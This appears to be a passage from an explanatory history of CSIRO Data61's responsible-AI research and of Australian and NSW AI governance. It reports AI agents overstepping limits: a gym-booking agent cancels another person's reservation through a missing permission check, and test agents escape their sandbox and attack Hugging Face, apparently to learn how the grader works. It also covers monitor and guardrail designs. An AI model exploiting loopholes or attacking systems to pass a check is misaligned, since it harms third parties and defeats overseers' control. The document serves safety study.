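The Question Bank also has eight questions asking foundation model suppliers for documents such as a summary of the training data, a testing report and energy use figures. A supplier may refuse to provide these unless a law requires it, so developers also need controls that work without the supplier's help.

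### Building around someone else's model

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems*, proposed a general plan for such systems, which developers can adapt. They revised it in July 2024, and according to CSIRO a version of the paper won the magazine *IEEE Software*'s best paper award. The plan has three layers:

| Layer | Component | What it does |
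|---|---|---|
| System | Context engineering | Works out what the user wants from typed requests, or from clicks, gestures and screen recordings |
| | Prompt optimiser | Rewrites the request, often with a template |
| | Prompt refusal | Rejects harmful or inappropriate requests |
| | Think aloud | Shows the user the intermediate steps and the reasons for them |
| | Foundation model | Produces the answer or plan; may be one very large model or a chain of several |
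| | Agents | A coordinator plans and delegates; workers carry out tasks and use tools |
| | Vector database | Finds relevant passages in the organisation's own documents |
| | Microkernel and adapter | Keep parts separate and translate between them, so that developers can replace them |
| | Governance via APIs | Keeps the model on a cloud service, where the provider can restrict its use |
| Operation | Verifier | A person or an AI checks outputs against requirements |
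| | Guardrails | Act on prompts, intermediate steps and final outputs |
| | Continuous risk assessor | Tracks risks and can change or reject a request |
| | AgentOps | Logs what goes into and out of each component |
| Supply chain | Human feedback and fine-tuning | Adjust the model's behaviour |
| | Tool and model registry | Lists the available tools and models |
| | AIBOM registry | Keeps a "bill of materials" showing where each component came from |
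| | Co-versioning registry | Records which versions of models and datasets belong together |

The group tested the plan on its own chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and helps scientists assess the risks of their AI projects. The chatbot rejects questions unrelated to responsible AI. To answer the others, it searches the Question Bank, the Pattern Catalogue and a database of AI incidents, and it shows its intermediate steps. A recorder saves the conversation, and a human expert can edit the answers. None of these controls requires access to GPT-4's internals.

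Lu and colleagues concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable", which is too strong a claim because they showed only that it could describe one chatbot. They had built the chatbot themselves, and its AIBOM registry was still unfinished. They gave no error rates. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) checked a related architecture for agents in much the same way, by matching it to two existing agents.

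The more useful part of the paper is its discussion of trade-offs. Training its own model gives an organisation control over the data but is expensive. A verifier catches mistakes but adds cost, so the researchers recommend one mainly where mistakes would be serious. Showing a system's reasoning can build trust but may reveal confidential information.

The researchers also expected foundation models to eventually absorb most of the other components. If a model absorbs its own verifier, nothing independent is left to check it. One of the paper's ten-year scenarios, however, keeps the risk assessor outside the model.

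### Guardrails in layers

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2024), Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues studied runtime guardrails, which check or block an agent's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. They reviewed 32 studies and classified guardrails by qualities such as accuracy, privacy, security, fairness and the ability to cope with new situations. They also classified them by seven design choices: action, target, scope, rules, autonomy, modality (such as text or images) and underlying technique.

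They found that existing guardrails mostly protected a single point, such as the prompt or the model's output. They proposed placing guardrails at several stages of the work and on the agent's goals, plans and tools. The name comes from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up.

In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an Australian case from 2026 that shows why the position of a guardrail matters. A user asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the waitlist. A filter on the user's request would have found nothing wrong, and one on the final message might have found only that the user was now third. A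 guardrail on the agent's use of tools could have blocked the cancellation, because the reservation belonged to someone else.

Extra layers of safeguards help only if they fail in different cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a technique that fails 1% of the time. The probability that safeguards A and B both fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed). If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If B misses everything that A misses, the risk is still 1%. Two guardrails built on similar language models may be closer to the second case.

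Guardrails also can't make up for a badly designed system. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering alone will not usually make an agent safe if its limits are vague and it has access to many tools. In the gym case, the simplest fix would have been for the booking software to check who owned each reservation.

### A pattern for agents at work

The group also extended its work on patterns to agents. In *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) describe 18 patterns drawn from an earlier review of 57 studies and from products already in use. The patterns help an agent understand a goal, make and check a plan, find tools or work with other agents. A decision chart helps developers choose between alternatives.

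In the "human reflection" pattern, the agent shows the user or an expert its plan and reasoning before it acts. The person marks the steps to change, and the agent revises the plan until the person approves it. If the gym agent had listed "cancel another member's reservation" as a step, the user could have rejected it. As it was, he asked the agent to undo the cancellation immediately, but it couldn't.

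Liu and colleagues list several drawbacks: repeated rounds of review cost money, people give vague feedback, and a user with a skewed view of the world can mislead the agent. The gym case suggests two more. First, the pattern fits the plan to the user's wishes, so a selfish user could approve the cancellation, and the person who loses the place has no say. Second, the agent found the loophole while working, so a plan approved at the start might have said only "check the waitlist". The agent would have to ask again whenever the plan changed.

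A developer can instead use "cross-reflection", in which another agent reviews the plan. This is easier to scale up, but the result depends on how good the reviewer is, and it can be harder to establish who is accountable for a mistake. The catalogue acknowledges that most of the benefits and drawbacks still need numerical measures, so it can't show which pattern is safer.

### Testing and assurance since 2025

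By August 2025 the group had about 40 full-time scientists and engineers. Lu's slides from that month, *Software Systems Research Group*, listed joint testing with AI safety institutes and a series of projects on evaluating agents. The projects included a safety simulator, a way to produce safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and research on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. The same year Bass, Lu, Weber and Zhu published *Engineering AI Systems* (Addison-Wesley, 2025), which covers software architecture and DevOps, the practice of combining software development and operations.

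Lu and Zhu also help lead the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide, which brings together CSIRO, the South Australian government and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning. The centre has four themes: misinformation, safe AI for the real world, evaluating the safety of AI systems, and causal AI. Lu leads the evaluation theme with Dino Sejdinovic, a machine learning professor. Boming Xia, who co-wrote the Question Bank, works at the centre on ways to keep evaluating agents throughout their life cycle.

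In September 2026 Lu and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed an architecture for assuring the safety of agents. One part of the software drafts a plan, and another, the harness, controls access to tools, data and networks. Before an important action, supervisory models and ordinary software checks provide evidence of its likely consequences and of whether the agent has permission to take it. The harness can then allow the action, stop it, refer it to a person or request a new plan. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent is less likely to notice the monitor and behave differently.

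Lu and Bengio based their architecture on recent incidents, which they sorted into ten kinds of failure. They attributed two mainly to the model, five to the surrounding system and three to both. They did not build or trial the architecture.

### Whether safety can depend on the model

Zhu had made a similar case on 17 August 2026, in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Zhu argued that instructions are always incomplete and that capable agents find routes nobody foresaw. More rules help, but nobody can list every route, and an agent has to understand its situation to know when a rule applies.

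Besides the gym case, Zhu used two incidents from cybersecurity tests. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, Anthropic told its agents that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had given them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on attacking.

In the second half of the article, which also appears as CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, Zhu discussed Bengio's proposal for a supervisory AI that would inspect an agent's plans. Recognising a bad step in a plan is easier than predicting it. But the supervisor can also be wrong, so Zhu concluded that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". CSIRO wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval of critical steps.

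Zhu also thought that countries may need to control the supervisors instead of relying on an overseas provider. That would be expensive if it meant training their own models. The group's chatbot ran on an overseas model, GPT-4.

There is a good case for putting more effort into the model itself. A model with sound judgement can handle situations that no rule covers, and its judgement still works when the outer controls fail. Lu and Bengio report an example from Anthropic's tests that Zhu left out, in which a newer Claude model also concluded that its target was probably real, and it stopped.

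Later findings about the OpenAI incident also count against relying on outside checks. Zhu wrote that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. Investigators later found that the agents already had a shortcut to the right answers but expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. Expecting this check gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face, which they did mainly to learn how the grader worked. In fact, the grader checked only the answers, not how the agents got them.

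Outside controls can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, aims to train a more trustworthy supervisor. The supervisor predicts the consequences of actions but has no goals of its own, and it is not rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions. It also treats human writing as evidence of what people said. If a company states that its product is safe, the supervisor learns that the company said so and judges the product's safety separately. Lu and Bengio present Scientist AI as one layer of their architecture, so the two sides differ less than they might seem to. Zhu claims only that nobody should rely on a single AI, which is compatible with building a much better model.

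The incidents support that claim. No improvement to a model will repair a weak password or a missing permission check, although a better model may decline to exploit them. But the incidents can't show how a developer should divide effort between the model and its surroundings. Anthropic's older and newer models were in different incidents, so something other than the model may explain why one stopped. To find out, researchers could give several models the same tasks, remove one safeguard at a time, and count the harmful actions that get through and the legitimate ones the safeguards block.

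## 2020 to 2026: advice to the federal and New South Wales governments, and the end of Data61 as a unit

Alongside this engineering research, Data61 helped governments write guidance on AI. The federal guidance is voluntary, but in New South Wales Data61 helped redesign an assessment that every state agency must carry out when it uses AI.

### The National AI Centre

The federal government gives businesses most of its advice on AI through the National AI Centre, which started inside CSIRO. Jon Whittle, who headed Data61 until November 2025, led the centre's creation, according to a staff email quoted by Information Age. By September 2024, when the centre released a national safety standard, it was part of the industry department. Data61 kept working with the centre, but as one of several outside contributors.

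### A standard written ahead of a law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten guardrails for organisations that use AI. They cover accountability, risk management, data, testing, human control, telling people when AI is used, letting them challenge it, sharing information with suppliers and customers, keeping records, and consulting the people affected. The centre thanked three partners for their expertise: Data61, the Gradient Institute and the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. It did not say which parts, if any, Data61 wrote.

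The Standard created no legal duties, but it was meant to prepare businesses for mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which the department was consulting on at the time. The first nine guardrails on the two lists closely matched. The tenth was a conformity assessment (a formal check that a system meets the rules) on the mandatory list and consultation with stakeholders on the voluntary one.

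The government later decided not to proceed with the mandatory guardrails. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, assistant minister Andrew Charlton explained that it relies instead on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, medicines and workplace safety. He argued that this gives "faster rules", because the regulators already understand their sectors. That is a good argument for products such as medical devices, which already have a regulator. But the decision also left businesses with one less reason to follow the Standard, which was preparing them for a law that was no longer coming.

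### How a guardrail became a practice

In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the Standard with its *Guidance for AI adoption*, which is also voluntary. The guidance condensed the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It also extended the advice to organisations that develop AI. It has a short version for small businesses and a long one for specialists.

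Data61's role is better documented here. CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)* credits Data61's Privacy Technology Group with leading two sections of the long version, 4.2 on transparency and explainability and 4.4 on AI-generated content. These sections now include most of the Standard's guardrail 6, on telling people when AI is involved. The wording below is shortened.

| Guardrail 6 in the Standard, 2024 | The Guidance, 2025 |
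|---|---|
| Have a requirement to disclose AI to people who deal with it directly or are affected by its decisions | Have a policy on when and how to inform these people |
| Have a process that helps people understand how the organisation uses AI | The process also covers what each system can do, its limits and its risks |
| Where stakeholders expect it, tell users about AI-generated content, for instance with labels or watermarks | Use methods that are proportionate and fit the purpose, as set out in separate guidance |
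| No separate clause on general-purpose AI | Have transparency measures for general-purpose AI that allow for unexpected uses and behaviour |

A bank that uses AI to help decide who gets a loan would commit under the Standard to telling applicants about the AI. Under the Guidance, it would write a policy on when and how applicants find out, and a policy of telling them very little could satisfy the clause. The introduction to this practice does say that people should understand when AI decisions affect them, so the aim is the same, but an auditor would check the bank against the looser clause.

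The Guidance includes a table that matches the old clauses with the new ones, but several of its entries for guardrail 6 refer to clauses 4.2.1 and 4.6.1, which do not exist. The matching text is in clauses 4.1.2 and 4.4.1. Whoever made the table probably worked from an earlier draft. A company that had organised its compliance around the Standard would have to find those clauses for itself.

The glossary also draws on work by Lu and Zhu's group. Its definition of "responsible AI" is adapted from Lu's work, cited by first name as "Qinghua et al.", and its definition of "evaluation" comes from a 2024 paper by Boming Xia and colleagues. Another clause directs developers to build ways of challenging decisions into the AI system itself, which only a few commenters on the 2019 discussion paper had considered.

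CSIRO has sometimes claimed more than this. In an article, CSIRO (2025) says that it "developed" the Guidance in partnership with the centre, and describes the document as a guide for organisations new to AI. That description fits the short version, which the National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements* credits to the Gradient Institute and the centre.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Section 4.4 is a single clause that refers readers to separate, voluntary guidance. *Being clear about AI-generated content* explains when and how to tell people that AI made or changed a text, image, recording or video. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, a watermark is information embedded in the content, sometimes invisibly, and metadata is information attached to the file, which is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot. CSIRO presents the guidance as part of its work with the centre but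 does not say who wrote it.

Stefan Hajkowicz, who had led the 2019 ethics framework project, pointed to this weakness in March 2024. According to the NSW Parliament's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2024), he told a state inquiry that researchers could not detect much of what generative AI produces, and that mandatory watermarks could be worth looking at. Under a voluntary scheme, honest publishers label their content but people who want to deceive do not. If watermarks were mandatory, anyone who left one out would at least have done something wrong.

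### How many organisations follow such advice

The Guidance quotes the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. The index rated 12% of organisations as "leading", four percentage points more than in 2024. Confidence fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, and smaller organisations had trouble with the practices that take the most staff and money.

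The Guidance does not give the sample size, so it is hard to tell how precise these figures are. The index came out in August 2025, two months before the Guidance, so it can't measure the Guidance's effect. It also can't show whether the 29% adopted their practices because of the Standard. But the Standard had been out for almost a year by then, and most of the organisations surveyed had still not done what they agreed they should do.

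### The international report and the AI Safety Institute

Zhu was Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report, which summarises the scientific evidence for governments but makes no specific policy recommendations.

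CSIRO has a more active role in the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The institute, part of the industry department, tests AI models and advises regulators but is not a regulator itself. Its *About us* page names CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, as technical partners.

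CSIRO also leads an alignment project, supported by the institute and British partners, on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems at scale. In July 2026, Charlton expected results later that year. The institute has little money for such work. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, put its budget at A$29.4 million over four years and compared it with the roughly A$460 million Britain allocated to its own institute in 2025.

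### A binding assessment in New South Wales

New South Wales introduced an AI assurance framework for its agencies in March 2022. Data61's documented role began with a later redesign, which the state announced in early 2026 as the AI Assessment Framework. The old version could take more than 40 hours to complete, and agencies rated their own risk. In the new version, an official answers 16 questions in about 15 minutes and a built-in scoring system calculates the risk rating, according to Digital NSW.

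According to CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI*, the New South Wales government led the redesign and came up with the main idea, while Data61 refined the logic, adjusted the scoring and tested the result. The idea is to separate intrinsic risk from design risk. Intrinsic risk comes from the task and would exist even if a person did it. It depends on the task's purpose, whether harm can be undone and who is affected. Design risk comes from choices such as how much the system does by itself, how sensitive its data is and whether people can get mistakes corrected. An agency can reduce design risk by building the system differently, but if the intrinsic risk is too high, it has to ask whether to use AI for the task at all.

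The framework then checks the answers in four layers:

1. The first layer looks for intrinsic risks, such as a use that affects health or fundamental rights.
2. The second looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that gives people no way to seek redress.
3. A safety net looks for high risks that the first two may have missed.
4. The last layer adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results. A mismatch can reveal an unusual case.

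The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The framework rates the chatbot as high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must then complete a privacy impact assessment, review cyber security and legal issues, meet accessibility requirements, and send the project to the state's AI Review Committee.

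The two partners, Digital NSW and CSIRO, describe intrinsic risk differently. Digital NSW uses the term for a system's risk before any safeguards, and assesses it partly by asking how autonomous the system is. CSIRO counts autonomy as a design risk. The difference matters to an agency that wants to lower its rating because, according to CSIRO, redesigning a system can reduce design risk but not intrinsic risk.

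Data61 tested the framework's logic on more than 2,400 uses of AI, and CSIRO reports that it "consistently surfaces high-risk cases". Only 20 of these were reference cases, chosen to check the ratings against a known level of risk. CSIRO gives no figure for how often the framework rated a case too low. Some of the reference cases came from the EU's AI Act and from databases of AI incidents, which CSIRO also lists among the framework's sources, so the test partly checked whether the framework agreed with its own sources. A better test would use new cases that independent experts had already rated.

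CSIRO's list of sources also includes the ten mandatory guardrails that the federal government proposed but then dropped. They still helped shape a tool that state agencies must use.

IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* summarises a 2026 report by the state's Auditor-General on how agencies use the framework. Agencies had assessed 13 of the 15 AI projects audited, and the other two were older than the framework. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment. All ten agencies examined kept a register of their AI, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. The summary does not separate the redesigned framework from the earlier version, so these figures are better evidence of compliance than of Data61's contribution. The assessment rate was much higher than the 29% in the national survey, although the survey covered a broader set of practices.

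In August 2026 New South Wales issued a policy requiring its agencies to follow Australia's AI Ethics Principles, Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*. The principles are still voluntary for businesses.

### Auditors, reviewers and a parliamentary inquiry

The rest of Data61's work for the state is harder to assess. In October 2025 it began a multi-year partnership with the Audit Office of New South Wales. iTnews' *Audit Office of NSW and Data61 explore AI for gov auditing* described the scope as finding uses for AI, planning pilot projects and comparing technologies. Auditor-General Bola Oyetunji was interested in predictive analytics and in making sense of large collections of documents, and said early signs were promising. Neither iTnews nor CSIRO described a working tool, explained how an auditor would check its output or reported any results.

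Ming Ding, who leads Data61's privacy technology group, suggested that auditors' methods could in turn guide people who supervise AI. Auditors already examine how other people work as well as what they produce. The comparison is useful but limited, because an auditor can ask an official to explain a decision, while an AI system's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

Data61 has no visible role in the AI Review Committee. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists no current CSIRO employee, although two members used to work there: Fang Chen, a data scientist, and Bill Simpson-Young, who now runs the Gradient Institute. The committee reviews systems that the framework rates as high or critical risk. An agency has to ask for the committee's advice but can ignore it.

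Data61 contributed to the state parliament's inquiry into AI. CSIRO sent a submission, and Hajkowicz and Paul Tyler, who led a data privacy team, appeared at the first hearing on 8 March 2024. Tyler explained that a "right to be forgotten" is hard to apply to a large AI model because nobody can find and remove one person's information, and information that seems to be gone may reappear when a user words a question cleverly. He said there was no technical solution yet.

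Hajkowicz told the committee that writing the ethics principles had been "pretty easy" and that the hard part was working out what they mean in a particular case. Hajkowicz recommended studying the EU's AI law without copying it, and warned that companies could face different rules from New South Wales, Victoria and the federal government. Hajkowicz thought Australia had paid too much attention to the risks of AI and too little to building it, and suggested that the state look at training models for health care or weather forecasting.

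### About 120 departures

In March 2024, the month of the hearing, Data61's leaders told staff that a funding shortfall could reduce the unit's operations by up to 20%. A one-off pandemic grant of A$454 million to CSIRO was ending that financial year. According to the CSIRO Staff Association, executives then denied for months that they planned to cut jobs at Data61. In November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing, CSIRO acknowledged that the unit had lost 120 jobs since July 2024.

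The union later obtained a breakdown showing 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that were not renewed, seven retirements and ten casual workers whom CSIRO let go. These add up to 118, so the figure of 120 is either rounded or leaves two people unexplained. Early-career researchers were the largest group, with 28 departures. The union says the numbers came from CSIRO, but a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the total to InnovationAus in April 2026.

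The union calls these departures "shadow cuts", though half of the people resigned. Of the 59 who resigned, 34 were on fixed-term contracts, and some may have left because they did not expect a renewal. The Community and Public Sector Union, which the Staff Association is part of, put the loss at around 20% of Data61's staff, the same proportion that the unit's leaders had mentioned in March 2024.

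Whittle left on 14 November 2025, the same day as Marcus Zipper, the head of CSIRO's manufacturing research. Neither responded to Information Age's questions. Whittle's former deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University in October, and Zhu became acting director. Also in October, while CSIRO's main AI unit was shrinking, the science minister, Tim Ayres, had told CSIRO to control its spending and focus on AI, quantum technologies and the move to net zero emissions.

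### The merger with Manufacturing

CSIRO began consulting staff about a merger later that November, and in April 2026 it told them that Data61 and Manufacturing would become one unit. Executives argued that the two faced similar problems in serving the rest of CSIRO and outside industries. They said a single unit could set joint targets, put research into use more easily, and give companies and government a single point of contact. In a newsletter, CSIRO (2026) called the new unit CSIRO Technology and said that the Data61 name would gradually disappear.

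The union described the merger as the scrapping of Data61 after two years of budget pressure. CSIRO's reasons for it are plausible, but they would support merging almost any two of its units and don't explain why an AI unit belongs with manufacturing. The budget pressure and losing both directors at once explain the timing better.

In July 2026 the Canberra Times reported that staff had heard that up to 140 more roles in the merged unit could be at risk. CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, said CSIRO had made no decision about these roles and spoke of moving staff to other parts of the organisation. The CSIRO Staff Association objected that the government had just given CSIRO an extra A$620 million, but most of that was for buildings and equipment, so CSIRO could not simply spend it on researchers. The union had better evidence of a problem with trust. In CSIRO's own staff survey, only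 28% thought that executives were accountable for their performance.

Zhu and Lu both stayed at CSIRO. Zhu was a research director in July 2026, when Charlton acknowledged him at the safety forum, and Lu still leads the Software Systems Research Group. CSIRO has not announced how the merger will affect that group. Hilton wants to use the merged unit's AI skills in agriculture, critical minerals, energy and biosecurity, which could leave fewer people to work on AI safety.
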